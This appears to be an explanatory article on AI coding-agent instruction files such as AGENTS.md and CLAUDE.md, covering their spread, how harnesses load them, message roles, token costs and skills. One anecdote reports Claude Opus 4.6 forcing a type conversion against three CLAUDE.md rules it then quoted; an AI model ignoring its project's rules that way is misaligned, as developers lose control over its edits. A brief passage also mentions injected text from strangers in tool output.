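# Project instruction files and context engineering for coding and workplace agents

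## What project instruction files are and how they spread

A project instruction file is a plain text file, kept with a software project's source code, that tells AI coding agents what the project is for, how to run its tests, and what not to change. It is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where ".md" stands for Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Developers began writing these files in 2024. By November 2026, there were well over a million on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code.

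Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model only takes in text and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it the task and a description of some tools, such as reading a file or running a command. When the model calls a tool, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text, and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor are all harnesses in this sense, and one model can run in several of them.

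A model can base its next reply only on what it learned in training and what fits in its context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

When a session ends, the agent loses what was in its context window. It starts the next session with the same general knowledge of programming but without what the team explained to it yesterday. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, compares this with how people join a project. Human contributors learn its norms when others review their work, while agents often start a task without that history. An agent can recover some of it by reading the code, but the code rarely shows that the team rejected a certain library last year, or why.

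Developers also rely more on written instructions when they supervise agents less. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) describes moving from assistants whose every suggestion he read to agents that work unwatched for hours or days. A developer who no longer corrects each suggestion as it appears has to write the corrections down beforehand.

Here is a short instruction file for an imaginary project:

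```
# Invoice service
Turns shop orders into PDF invoices. A correct total matters
more than a fast response.

- Run the tests with `make test-unit`, not `npm test`: the
  Makefile sets variables that the tests need.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents.
- Put each new endpoint in its own file under `src/routes/`.
- Never edit a file in `migrations/` that is already on main.
- Ask a maintainer before you add a dependency.
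```

"Migrations" are scripts that change the structure of a database, "main" is the shared version of the code, and a "dependency" is an outside library. The line about tests is based on a sample in *The AGENTS.md Maturity Curve* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan would keep only what an agent cannot find out from the code. `npm test` is the obvious guess in many projects, but it is wrong here, and the agent might discover why only after some confusing failures.

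### From Cursor's rules to a shared file name

Cursor introduced one of the early formats, a file called `.cursorrules`, in *Improved Copilot++ UX, New GPT-4 Model* (2024), a changelog entry of 12 April 2024. The file holds rules that apply to a whole repository, meaning a project's files and their change history. Cursor suggested including background on the project, style guidelines, or notes on commonly used methods. Version 0.45 added a directory, `.cursor/rules`, for several rule files that the agent chooses from. A forum reply by Cursor staff member Rie (2025) shows that this version was out by 28 January 2025.

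GitHub took a similar path with Copilot, its coding assistant. It announced custom instructions at its Universe conference in 2024, according to a recap by the consultancy Arctiq. On 21 January 2025, GitHub extended support for the Copilot file, `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, to the chat on its website (GitHub, 2025). Until then the file had worked only in Microsoft's editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. The feature became generally available in VS Code in March. That month, *Context is all you need* (Conery and Holland, 2025) recommended the file as a way to get better results from shorter prompts. At this stage, instruction files still typically guided a chat assistant while a developer watched.

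CLAUDE.md arrived early in 2025 with Claude Code, which works from the command line and carries out whole tasks. It caught on quickly. Zarzycki looked at popular repositories whose oldest surviving instruction file dates from January to August 2025 and found that 73.7% had started with CLAUDE.md. Projects whose contributors used different tools now needed several files with much the same text.

OpenAI and others put forward AGENTS.md in August 2025 to end this duplication with a single filename that any harness could look for. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation to look after AGENTS.md and two other projects. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the other two were Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside data, and Goose,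 an agent framework from the payments company Block. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part.

Anthropic thus backed the foundation while its own harness still did not read AGENTS.md. In August 2026 the blog KernelTalks guessed that this was because CLAUDE.md was older than the shared format and already tied to functions that AGENTS.md had never covered, such as the notes Claude Code keeps for itself between sessions. That changed on 18 September 2026 with version 2.1.277 of Claude Code, which uses AGENTS.md in a folder that has no CLAUDE.md, according to the announcement reproduced in *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026).

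Many projects had already made one file point to the other. In October 2026, Zarzycki counted 2,388 popular repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md only directed agents to AGENTS.md, through a link, an import or a short pointer, while in 182 AGENTS.md pointed to CLAUDE.md. The share of new adopters who started with CLAUDE.md had also fallen, to 17.1% since May. The September release seems to have contributed little to this decline. AGENTS.md came first for 60.8% of new adopters in the 29 days before the release and 68.6% in the 29 days after, a rise that Zarzycki interprets as the continuation of an existing trend.

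Sarajčić, who develops a rival system called Kogen, objects to the convergence. He argues that planning, building and reviewing agents in the same repository need different instructions, and that a reviewer that reads the builder's guidance adopts the builder's view of the task. He offers no measurements to support this, and he has a product to promote. His other objection, which is easier to confirm, is that a common file name leaves each harness free to find, combine and interpret the files in its own way, so the same AGENTS.md can have different effects in different tools. According to VS Code's documentation, the harness a user selects, not the model, determines which instruction files apply.

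### The term "context engineering"

While the file formats multiplied, people who built on language models were looking for a name for the wider task of deciding what information to give a model. Many disliked the established phrase, "prompt engineering". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, had defended it but conceded that most people considered it a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot.

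The term "context engineering" caught on within about a week in June 2025. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote on X that he preferred it to "prompt engineering" because the skill lies in giving the model everything it would need for the task to be solvable. *“Context Engineering” > “Prompt Engineering”* (2025) dates his post to 18 June and says he coined the term, "or at least popularized" it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy adopted it on 25 June, according to *Prompts vs. Context* (Breunig, 2025). Karpathy described the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step", including task descriptions, examples, retrieved documents, tools and the history of the session.

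On 29 September 2025, Anthropic defined context engineering more fully as "the set of strategies for curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while a model runs. On Anthropic's account, prompt engineering means writing and organising instructions, which can be done once. Context engineering recurs at every step, because an agent in a loop keeps producing new material (file contents, error messages, its own earlier replies) and somebody or something has to select from it. An instruction file is the most static part of the context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start and looks up most other files when it needs them.

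### How many projects have one

Sharma counted AGENTS.md files with GitHub's code search, excluding archived repositories and copies of other projects ("forks"). The search returned 1.4 million files on 27 November 2026. For the starting count, he used archived versions of the format's website, agents.md, which displays the result of the same query. Versions from 18 August 2025 onward show "over 20k", so the number of files grew about 70-fold in fifteen months.

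The curve between those dates rests on only four points. Two are early readings from the website, which showed "over 20k" until December 2025 and "over 60k" throughout 2026. The other two are Sharma's own counts from September and November 2026. His figure of growth by about a third every month is an average across all four. The number rose by 46% between his own two counts, or roughly a fifth per month, so growth may already have slowed.

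The number of files is also larger than the number of projects, because a large repository often has one AGENTS.md for each of its parts. OpenAI's main repository at one time held 88. Sharma therefore ran a second search for files at the root (top level) of a repository, where there can be only one. It returned 719,000, about half of the total. Other accounts have confused files with projects. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) refers to more than 60,000 repositories, and The Decoder, following the Linux Foundation, refers to more than 60,000 projects, although the number on the website came from a count of files. There were 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files in November, and slightly more repositories had a CLAUDE.md at the root than an AGENTS.md.

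Zarzycki looked at established projects, whereas totals for all of GitHub include many small and personal ones. The study covered all 22,854 repositories that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% of repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars to 37.0% of those with between 10,000 and 100,000, and 59.6% of the 89 with more than 100,000. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. More than three quarters of the repositories with either file added their oldest surviving one in 2026.

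| Format | Tool it came with | Introduced | Share of the 22,854 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.cursorrules` | Cursor | April 2024 | 0.4% |
| `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | GitHub Copilot | 2024 | 4.5% |
| `.cursor/rules/` | Cursor | January 2025 | 1.5% |
| CLAUDE.md at the root | Claude Code | early 2025 | 15.1% |
| AGENTS.md at the root | shared by several tools | August 2025 | 21.7% |

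The shares overlap because many projects have more than one format. Zarzycki finds at least one of the formats on his list in 29.1% of projects. Earlier estimates he cites range from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of repositories already known to use agents, but they are based on different samples and definitions of an instruction file, so comparing them with his figure doesn't show how much adoption has grown.

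Projects about language models and agents make up 27.9% of repositories with an instruction file, versus 13.3% of comparable repositories without one. The people closest to the tools have thus taken up the practice most readily. The census counts only whether a file is present and doesn't measure whether any agent reads it.

Sharma found a similar pattern in the hundred most-starred repositories across all languages. Microsoft's VS Code was the earliest of the current adopters, adding a Copilot file in November 2024. The number of adopters reached 21 by the end of 2025, 47 in September 2026 and 52 two months later. The Linux kernel and the public Claude Code repository were among those added in those two months.

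At the end of September 2026, however, OpenAI deleted the AGENTS.md file from its Codex repository, along with all other agent guidance there. In *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md*, Vaughan (2026) had called that file arguably the most consequential AGENTS.md in existence, because it governed how Codex contributed to its own code. Sharma reports the deletion but gives no reason for it, and no stated reason has come to light. OpenAI may have moved the guidance elsewhere, or found that its newer models did as well without it. These explanations would lead to very different lessons, and the deletion alone doesn't show whether either is right.

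### Goals, conventions and constraints

An instruction file contains different kinds of instructions. In the invoice example, "a correct total matters more than a fast response" is a goal. The agent has to work out how to apply it in each case, and a reviewer may find it hard to tell from the finished code whether the goal had any effect.

Using whole cents, putting each endpoint in its own file and running `make test-unit` are project conventions. Another project could do these things differently and work just as well, so an agent cannot derive them from general knowledge. Most conventions are easy to check. For example, anyone can see where a new endpoint went, but you need the session record to check which test command the agent ran.

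The lines about migrations and dependencies are constraints, which apply whatever else the task seems to require. Breaking a constraint even once can matter more than following it many times. For example, if an agent edits a migration that has already run on some machines, their databases will no longer match those set up later, and handling later migrations correctly won't fix the mismatch.

A line's wording doesn't reliably show what kind of instruction it is. For example, "Not `npm test`" is worded as a prohibition but is part of a convention. The word "never" doesn't give a constraint any special force either, because the harness passes the whole file to the model as text. According to Sharma, that text influences the model's output along with the task, the code and the tool results, and nothing in the agent checks afterwards that the model followed the rules. VS Code likewise warns users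 that instructions guide the model but don't guarantee compliance, and that they don't replace tests or security controls. A team that must prevent every wrong edit in `migrations/` therefore needs a safeguard outside the file, such as a hook, which is a script that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

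## How an instruction file reaches the model

A harness has to find an instruction file before passing it to the model, and Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot each search differently. Suppose the invoice project has an AGENTS.md at the root and a second, shorter one in `src/routes/` that covers endpoints. If a developer starts an agent at the root and asks for a new endpoint, whether the second file reaches the model depends on the harness.

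### Finding the files

Codex doesn't load the file in `src/routes/`. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first looks in the developer's home directory for a personal file, `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`. It then checks each folder from the project root down to the one where the session started, taking at most one file from each. This session started at the root, so Codex checks only that folder. To load the file, the developer would have to start the session in `src/routes/`. According to VS Code, opening a file from a subfolder in the editor doesn't change where the session runs. An earlier version of Codex's built-in prompt, preserved in the code change *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*, partly addressed this with an instruction to check for further AGENTS.md files when working in other folders.

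Claude Code loads the instruction files in the starting folder and in every folder above it, then adds those from folders below when the agent works there. In the invoice project, it would load the second file when the agent opened an existing endpoint. By default, a CLAUDE.md in any folder above the starting one also prevents the fallback to AGENTS.md, as does a CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes that a developer keeps out of the shared repository. Anthropic warns that a developer who adds private notes to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude from reading the shared file, unless they change a setting.

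Cursor and Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, also load the second file when the agent works in its folder. GitHub lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md (the Google equivalent) among the files that Copilot CLI reads, along with Copilot's own. If two of them are identical, Copilot CLI drops the copy. Cursor also reads AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, but its own rule files give a team more control. Cursor's *Rules* describes four settings for when a rule loads: in every session, when a matching file is in the context, when the agent judges from a short description that the rule is relevant, or only when the user mentions it. According to Cursor's *Rules* help page, the rules don't apply to tab completion, inline edits or Bugbot, which reviews proposed changes.

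### When the files disagree

All four harnesses combine the files they find, so a specific file normally adds to a general one instead of replacing it. OpenAI writes that in Codex, files nearer the working folder "override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt". The earlier guidance is still in the prompt, so this works only if the model gives priority to the later text. Codex replaces guidance only when a folder contains an AGENTS.override.md, which it reads instead of the AGENTS.md in that folder.

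Claude Code puts the broadest instructions first and the most specific last, but if a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude may follow either.

Cursor ranks team rules above project rules and project rules above personal ones. Copilot's order varies by product. The CLI has no general order of precedence, while Copilot on GitHub's website gives precedence to the nearest AGENTS.md. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* lists five levels, with instructions the user enters by hand first, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md fourth, and the organisation's instructions last. A company would therefore expect its central rules to override project instructions in Cursor but not under Microsoft's order.

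### Imports and size limits

An instruction file can import other files. In Claude Code, a line such as `@docs/testing.md` inserts that file's text at launch, and the inserted file can import others, up to four levels deep. This helps with organisation but saves no tokens, because everything loads together. If the instruction file instead contains a sentence such as "Read `docs/testing.md`", that file's text enters the context only if the model opens it.

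An import that works in one harness may not work in another. Claude Code can import a file from the developer's home directory into a project file, after asking for approval, whereas Copilot CLI ignores any path that leads outside the repository. OpenAI describes no import syntax for AGENTS.md in Codex, so an import line would presumably give the model only the file's name, without its contents.

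Size limits differ even more. Codex stops adding project files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the developer raises the limit. That is roughly 8,200 tokens, using the estimate of four bytes per token in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*. Codex adds files from the root down, so it leaves out the files closest to the working directory first.

Claude Code loads each launch file in full if it is 4 MiB or smaller and skips it otherwise. A 4 MiB file is just over a million tokens by estimate, so a file within the limit could still fill the largest context window Anthropic lists. The lower limit on files that load during the session is the one that matters in practice. With a window of 200,000 tokens, Claude Code gives the model only the first 40,000 characters of such a file, with a note to read the rest. With a window of a million tokens, the limit is 150,000 characters on recent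 models.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main project files | CLAUDE.md, otherwise AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, `.cursor/rules/` | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md |
| Folders below the starting folder | Once the agent works there | No | Once the agent works there | Once the agent works there |
| Personal instructions | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | `~/.cursor/rules` or account settings | `~/.copilot/copilot-instructions.md` |
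| Conflicts | Either may win | Later text should win | Team, then project, then personal | No general order |
| Imports | `@path`, up to four levels | None described | `@filename` | `@path`, within the repository |
| Size | 4 MiB per file at launch | 32 KiB combined | Advice: under 500 lines | No limit stated |

### Message roles

The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, which the harness and the model provider divide into messages. Each message has a role. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have, and lists four in descending order: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own replies). The first request in a Codex session looks like this:

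1. OpenAI's system message, the tool definitions and Codex's own instructions
2. A developer message about the sandbox, which limits what commands can touch
3. Any developer instructions from the user's settings
4. User messages with the text of the AGENTS.md files
5. A user message with the current folder and command shell
6. The user's request

Tool results enter the context as the work proceeds. Developers train models on examples in which two messages conflict and the correct reply follows the higher-ranking one. They also train models to treat tool output as information rather than instructions, since a web page or file may contain text from a stranger. This instruction hierarchy is a learned tendency, and no program compares the messages and deletes the lower-ranking one.

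In Codex, AGENTS.md has the same role as the user's typed request, so the role doesn't determine which takes precedence when they conflict. In the earlier Codex prompt, direct user instructions explicitly took precedence over AGENTS.md, and a file deeper in the project took precedence over one higher up. That prompt also described the files as part of the developer message, so OpenAI seems to have since moved them down a rank. The model may still follow them closely, because OpenAI says it trained the model to do so. OpenAI also puts each file in a separate message under a heading that names its folder.

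Claude Code likewise sends CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt. Developers can add an instruction to the system prompt with the launch option `--append-system-prompt`. If a project's commit rules conflict with Claude Code's built-in ones, Anthropic recommends turning off the built-in ones rather than relying on the model to resolve the conflict.

Cursor calls its rules "system-level instructions" and puts them at the start of the context, but doesn't name the message role. The *copilot customizations spec*, a document from a Microsoft repository, describes Copilot's instruction files as additions to the system prompt. The same AGENTS.md therefore nominally ranks higher in Copilot than in Codex. Experiments are needed to determine how models act when sources conflict, because the role label alone can't show it.

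### The note around CLAUDE.md

TechTrenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* repeats a claim from the site DEV Community that Claude Code wraps CLAUDE.md in a note that the instructions "may or may not be relevant". TechTrenches concludes that Claude Code weakens the rules it should enforce.

The current wording is hard to check. Anthropic's documentation for CLAUDE.md doesn't reproduce such a note, and Claude Code's source code isn't public, which is why *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) excluded it from a study of thirteen coding agents. The quotation is therefore second-hand, and Anthropic may have changed the text since. Even if accurate, the quotation doesn't show that the note lowers compliance. Many lines in a project-wide file won't be relevant to a given task, so a reminder of that could be harmless. Testing the effect would require running the same tasks with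 and without the note.

TechTrenches also describes a failure that needs no such explanation. The author's CLAUDE.md had three rules about types, which declare what kind of data a piece of code handles. When types in three files didn't match, Claude Opus 4.6 forced a conversion at one point instead of correcting the declarations. Asked why, it quoted all three rules word for word. Unless it reopened the file to answer, the rules were in its context when it broke them.

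Loading an instruction file puts its text in the model's context but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. VS Code advises users to check whether the harness discovered the file, whether it included the file in the request, and whether the agent followed it. In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch, and in Copilot CLI, `/instructions` lists those it discovered. To see whether the agent followed a file, the developer has to look at the agent's work.

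### Other ways to configure an agent

In *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI and found eight ways to configure an agent from within a repository, ranging from static text to executable programs. They then looked for these methods in 2,923 established open-source repositories that used at least one of the tools. The table shows the share of the 1,305 repositories using Claude Code that had each method.

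| Mechanism | What it provides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | Standing text, such as CLAUDE.md | 94.6% |
| Rules | Separate instructions, often for certain files | 8.0% |
| Commands | Saved prompts that the user triggers | 11.3% |
| Skills | Instructions and resources for particular tasks | 9.6% |
| Subagents | Specialised agents with their own context | 6.7% |
| Settings | Options for the harness | 15.6% |
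| Hooks | Scripts that run at fixed points | 3.2% |
| MCP servers | Connections to outside tools and data | 4.5% |

The percentages count everything in the repository, regardless of which tool it was for. The 8.0% for rules probably comes largely from projects that also used Cursor, since the study listed no rules mechanism for Claude Code. Anthropic now documents one, the folder `.claude/rules/`, so the finding that no tool offered all eight may no longer hold.

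Context files, rules, commands and skills mostly supply text for the model to act on, while settings and hooks change what the harness does. Hooks appeared in only 3.2% of the repositories that used Claude Code and 0.9% of those that used Copilot.

### What the file costs in tokens

The median instruction file in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, or about 1,227 tokens, assuming six bytes per word, including the space, and four bytes per token. That is 0.6% of a 200,000-token context window and 0.12% of a million-token one. A file with the same number of words but many paths and commands would use somewhat more tokens.

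Because the harness sends everything again at each step, the model receives the median file 40 times in a session of 40 calls. Prompt caching reduces the cost by letting the provider reuse its earlier computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. Suppose, for illustration, that input costs $5 per million tokens, that storing text in the cache costs a quarter more than the normal price, and that reading it back costs a tenth:

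```
Without caching: 40 × 1,227                       = 49,080 tokens
With caching:    1.25 × 1,227 + 39 × 0.1 × 1,227  ≈  6,319 tokens

(at full price)
```

The file then costs about 25 cents per session without caching and 3 cents with it. Real prices vary by provider and model, but the saving always requires the earlier text to be in the cache on each call. Bolin explains that in Codex, the new prompt must begin with exactly the same text as the old one. An instruction file near the start can therefore be reused as long as nothing before it changes. If the developer switches models or the list of tools changes mid-session, the provider has to process the file and most of the conversation again at full price.

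The rest of the session usually uses far more tokens than the file. If each call adds 1,000 tokens of replies and tool results, the model receives 780,000 tokens of history over the 40 calls, about sixteen times as many as for the file. Rombaut cites measurements by Fan and colleagues, who call this growth a "token snowball". A short line in the file can add far more tokens to the history than the line itself contains, for example by making the agent run a test suite after every edit when that suite prints thousands of lines.

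## Documentation the agent looks up during a task

A harness can leave a project's documentation on disk and give the agent a way to find it, instead of putting it into the context at the start. The agent can search the repository for words, search an index by meaning, or open a skill, a packaged set of instructions whose short description is always in the context.

### Searching by words and by meaning

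Suppose an agent has to change how the invoice service rounds its totals. With text search, usually through a command-line program called grep, it would go about this as follows:

1. The model calls the search tool with a word or pattern, such as `round`.
2. The harness runs the search and returns every matching line with its file name.
3. The model opens a promising file, or tries another word.

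Grep needs no preparation and always searches the current files. But if the model searches for "round" and the relevant function is named `to_cents`, with no "round" nearby, it has to guess a better search term.

Semantic search starts before the task:

1. The harness splits the files into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
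2. During the task, the agent writes a query in ordinary words, such as "where do we round invoice totals?", and the embedding model turns that into a vector too.
3. The harness returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's.

This search can find `to_cents` even when the query doesn't contain the name, but the harness has to build the index and keep it up to date. Cursor offers both methods. According to a copy of its documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the agent uses grep to find a specific name, and semantic search followed by grep to answer a question about a concept. Cursor doesn't index anything listed in the project's ignore files, so a team that lists its documentation folder there also hides it from semantic search.

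Most published comparisons favour semantic search, but by very different margins. Cursor's post of 6 November 2025 reports that semantic search made answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate on average, with gains of 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. Cursor trained the embedding model it was testing. The effect was smaller in everyday use. Notes on a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference cite a live test by Cursor in which users kept 2.6% more of the agent's code in projects with at least 1,000 files. The notes add that semantic search makes little difference to many requests in such a test, which lowers the average. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search cut the time per task by 2%, with no change in quality.

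*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026) found a much larger gap. Semantic search answered 65.2% of questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for grep, and cost less than half as much per correct answer. However, the grep searches ran in a separate subagent that passed only a condensed result to the main agent, so some of the 19-point gap may come from what the subagent left out.

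*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models to find the code relevant to a task. Semantic search picked the right files more reliably at every stage of training, but one model did better with grep at picking the right functions and classes. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) kept the searched text the same and found that how well the methods worked varied by harness. A team therefore can't assume that one method's lead in Cursor will hold in Claude Code. Most of these tests measure how well agents find code, so the results for documentation could differ.

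### How a skill loads

Anthropic introduced Skills in October 2025, according to The Decoder, and the format is now an open standard. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which might look like this in the invoice project:

```
---
name: change-invoice-template
description: How to change the PDF layout and update the
  sample invoices. Use for any task in `templates/`.
---
1. Edit the template, then run `make render-samples`.
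2. Compare the new PDFs with those in `samples/`.
3. If a column has moved, follow `references/columns.md`.
```

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes how a skill loads. When the session starts, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the context, which takes about 100 tokens. If the model judges that the description fits the task, it opens the body, which should be shorter than 5,000 tokens. It reads `references/columns.md` only if a column has moved.

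The saving grows with the number of skills. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for a company's own programming language, includes a plugin with 40 skills. At the sizes above, their descriptions would take up about 4,000 tokens and their bodies up to 200,000, enough to fill a standard context window before the agent starts work.

### Vercel's test of skills against an index

Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites. Models often write code for older versions because their training data ends before the latest release. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compared ways of giving an agent the current documentation. The tests focused on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and absent from the models' training data. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* dates the post to 27 January 2026.

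| Setup | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill, no prompting | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

("Lint" is an automatic check for style and common mistakes.)

Without prompting, the agent didn't open the skill in 56% of cases. That can't fully explain why the overall pass rate didn't rise, because the agent did open the skill in the other 44%. Perhaps it opened the skill mainly in tests it would have passed anyway.

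Vercel then added an instruction to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project before opening the skill. The agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose to 79%. When the instruction was instead "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid less attention to the project. In one test it wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to the configuration file.

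The setup that passed every test put an 8-kilobyte index (about 2,000 tokens) in AGENTS.md. The index listed the paths of the documentation files and came with an instruction to rely on them over knowledge from training. The agent still had to open the files it needed, so this was also on-demand lookup, but it no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation. However, Vercel didn't test the index and the instruction separately.

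Vercel doesn't name the model or say how many tests it ran. At least 19 tests are needed to produce all these percentages. If there were 19, the index passed four more tests than the prompted skill and nine more than the setup without documentation. If the setups were equally good and chance decided each test on which they differed, the index would win all four about once in 16 times, and all nine about once in 512. The evidence that documentation helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an index is better than a prompted skill. Vercel also wrote the tests and chose functions for which documentation matters most.

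Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports a later run of 21 tests with named models, dated 17 March 2026. With AGENTS.md, success rose from 71% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 86% to 95% for GPT-5.4. The published table has no results for skills, so it supports only the first of those conclusions. Next.js now uses a short block in AGENTS.md to direct agents to its bundled documentation, and offers skills for procedures with several steps.

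### Recognising that something is missing

An agent looks up information only if something in its context suggests that it should. A model trained on an older version of Next.js can write fluent code for that version when nothing in the task indicates that the functions have changed, whereas a missing file would produce an error message. Agents also rarely open a company's policy files unprompted, because a request usually looks complete without them.

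A longer list of skills makes it harder for an agent to choose the right ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used SkillsBench, a set of tasks with expert-written skills, and found that pass rates fell when agents had to find skills in a large collection instead of receiving suitable ones. Agents left useful skills unopened, and some of the skills they opened lacked information the task needed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed to separate these two problems. It runs each task without skills, then with skills a person chose, then with a whole library. The difference between the first two runs measures the value of the skills' content, and the difference between the last two measures how much performance drops when the agent has to choose.

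### The case for looking things up

Despite this weakness, some text shouldn't load at the start. A framework's documentation may be too long for the context window, and a procedure that matters in one task out of fifty would take up space in the other forty-nine.

Irrelevant instructions can also hurt the agent's performance. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on tasks in simulated apps, with a rule that the agent must match names to contacts before requesting a payment. The rule helped when people were sharing expenses (+0.50 on the paper's measure of its effect) but hurt in tasks that involved only one app (−0.67), where it made the agent check contacts it didn't need. The average effect was close to zero, which hid both results. But such harm may be less common than it looks. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found fewer apparent drops in performance on SkillsBench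 than random variation between runs would produce alone.

Rules that apply to every task can be in the agent's context from the start, because the agent doesn't have to choose which ones are relevant. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) put its whole set of skills into the system prompt for this reason. In the invoice project, the rule about whole cents belongs in AGENTS.md, while the steps for changing a template can stay in a skill until the agent needs them.

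### A short file that points to longer ones

Many projects need both, and a team at OpenAI found a compromise while building a product with Codex. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. They began with one big AGENTS.md, but it left less room in the context window for the task and the code, and agents missed important constraints among the many rules. The file also went out of date quickly, and the team had no good way to check it automatically.

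The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a folder called `docs/`, which held the design decisions, plans and product specifications. A file of this kind for the invoice service might include:

```
- Changing the PDF layout: `docs/templates.md`
- Before any database change, read `docs/migrations.md`
- Why we left the old payment library: `docs/payments.md`
```

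The second line specifies when to read the document as well as where to find it, so the agent doesn't have to work out that database changes need special care. An index can also go out of date, and Lopopolo's team wrote scripts to check that the documents were current and linked to each other. Another agent regularly looked for pages that no longer matched the code and proposed corrections.

The same approach works within a skill. The main file of one skill in the *AgentScript-Eval* plugin went from 830 lines to 461, and the skill's reference material was split into smaller files with little change in its total length.

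Lopopolo's account is a company's report on its own product, with no comparison group. The team also changed its tests, tools and code structure during the project, so nobody can tell how much the shorter file contributed. Lopopolo warns against assuming the results will carry over to other projects without similar investment.

### Which lines in a skill make a difference

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, tested whether models follow the rules that maintainers add to a skill. They collected the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and picked out new lines that named a command, a path or an identifier. For each line they generated a request that needed the rule without mentioning it, and gave the request to models with the old version of the skill and then with the new one. Average compliance across 16 open-weight models rose from about 25% to 66%. Five closed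 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, improved by similar amounts on a smaller set.

The gain came mainly from commands and paths that the old skill had not mentioned. For these, compliance rose by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old skill already contained the name, compliance rose by only 8 points, partly because it started at 61%. Adding just the new rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of the full effect, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

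Adding `make render-samples` to a skill that lacks it should help far more than repeating it in a second place. The study can't show that goals or general advice are less useful, because it tested only rules that a program could check by searching for particular words.

Wang and colleagues also ran four agents on 80 tasks in real repositories. When the skill was already in the context, the agents took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the new version than with the old one. When they had to decide whether to open the skill, they kept about half of that gain on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way, though it ran each task only once, while three open models kept about 38% of their gain. Opening a skill's body increased the tokens used in a task by about half.

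*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a skill loses when a model rewrites it. Six models each revised expert-written skills thirty times, trying to improve them without seeing any results. Their average pass rate on SkillsBench then fell by 14.6 points. The researchers also had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, to see which parts of the expert's text it would have produced anyway. Restoring only the lost passages that appeared in none of those ten skills recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost passages. A team that asks an agent to tidy up its skills may therefore lose their most valuable lines.

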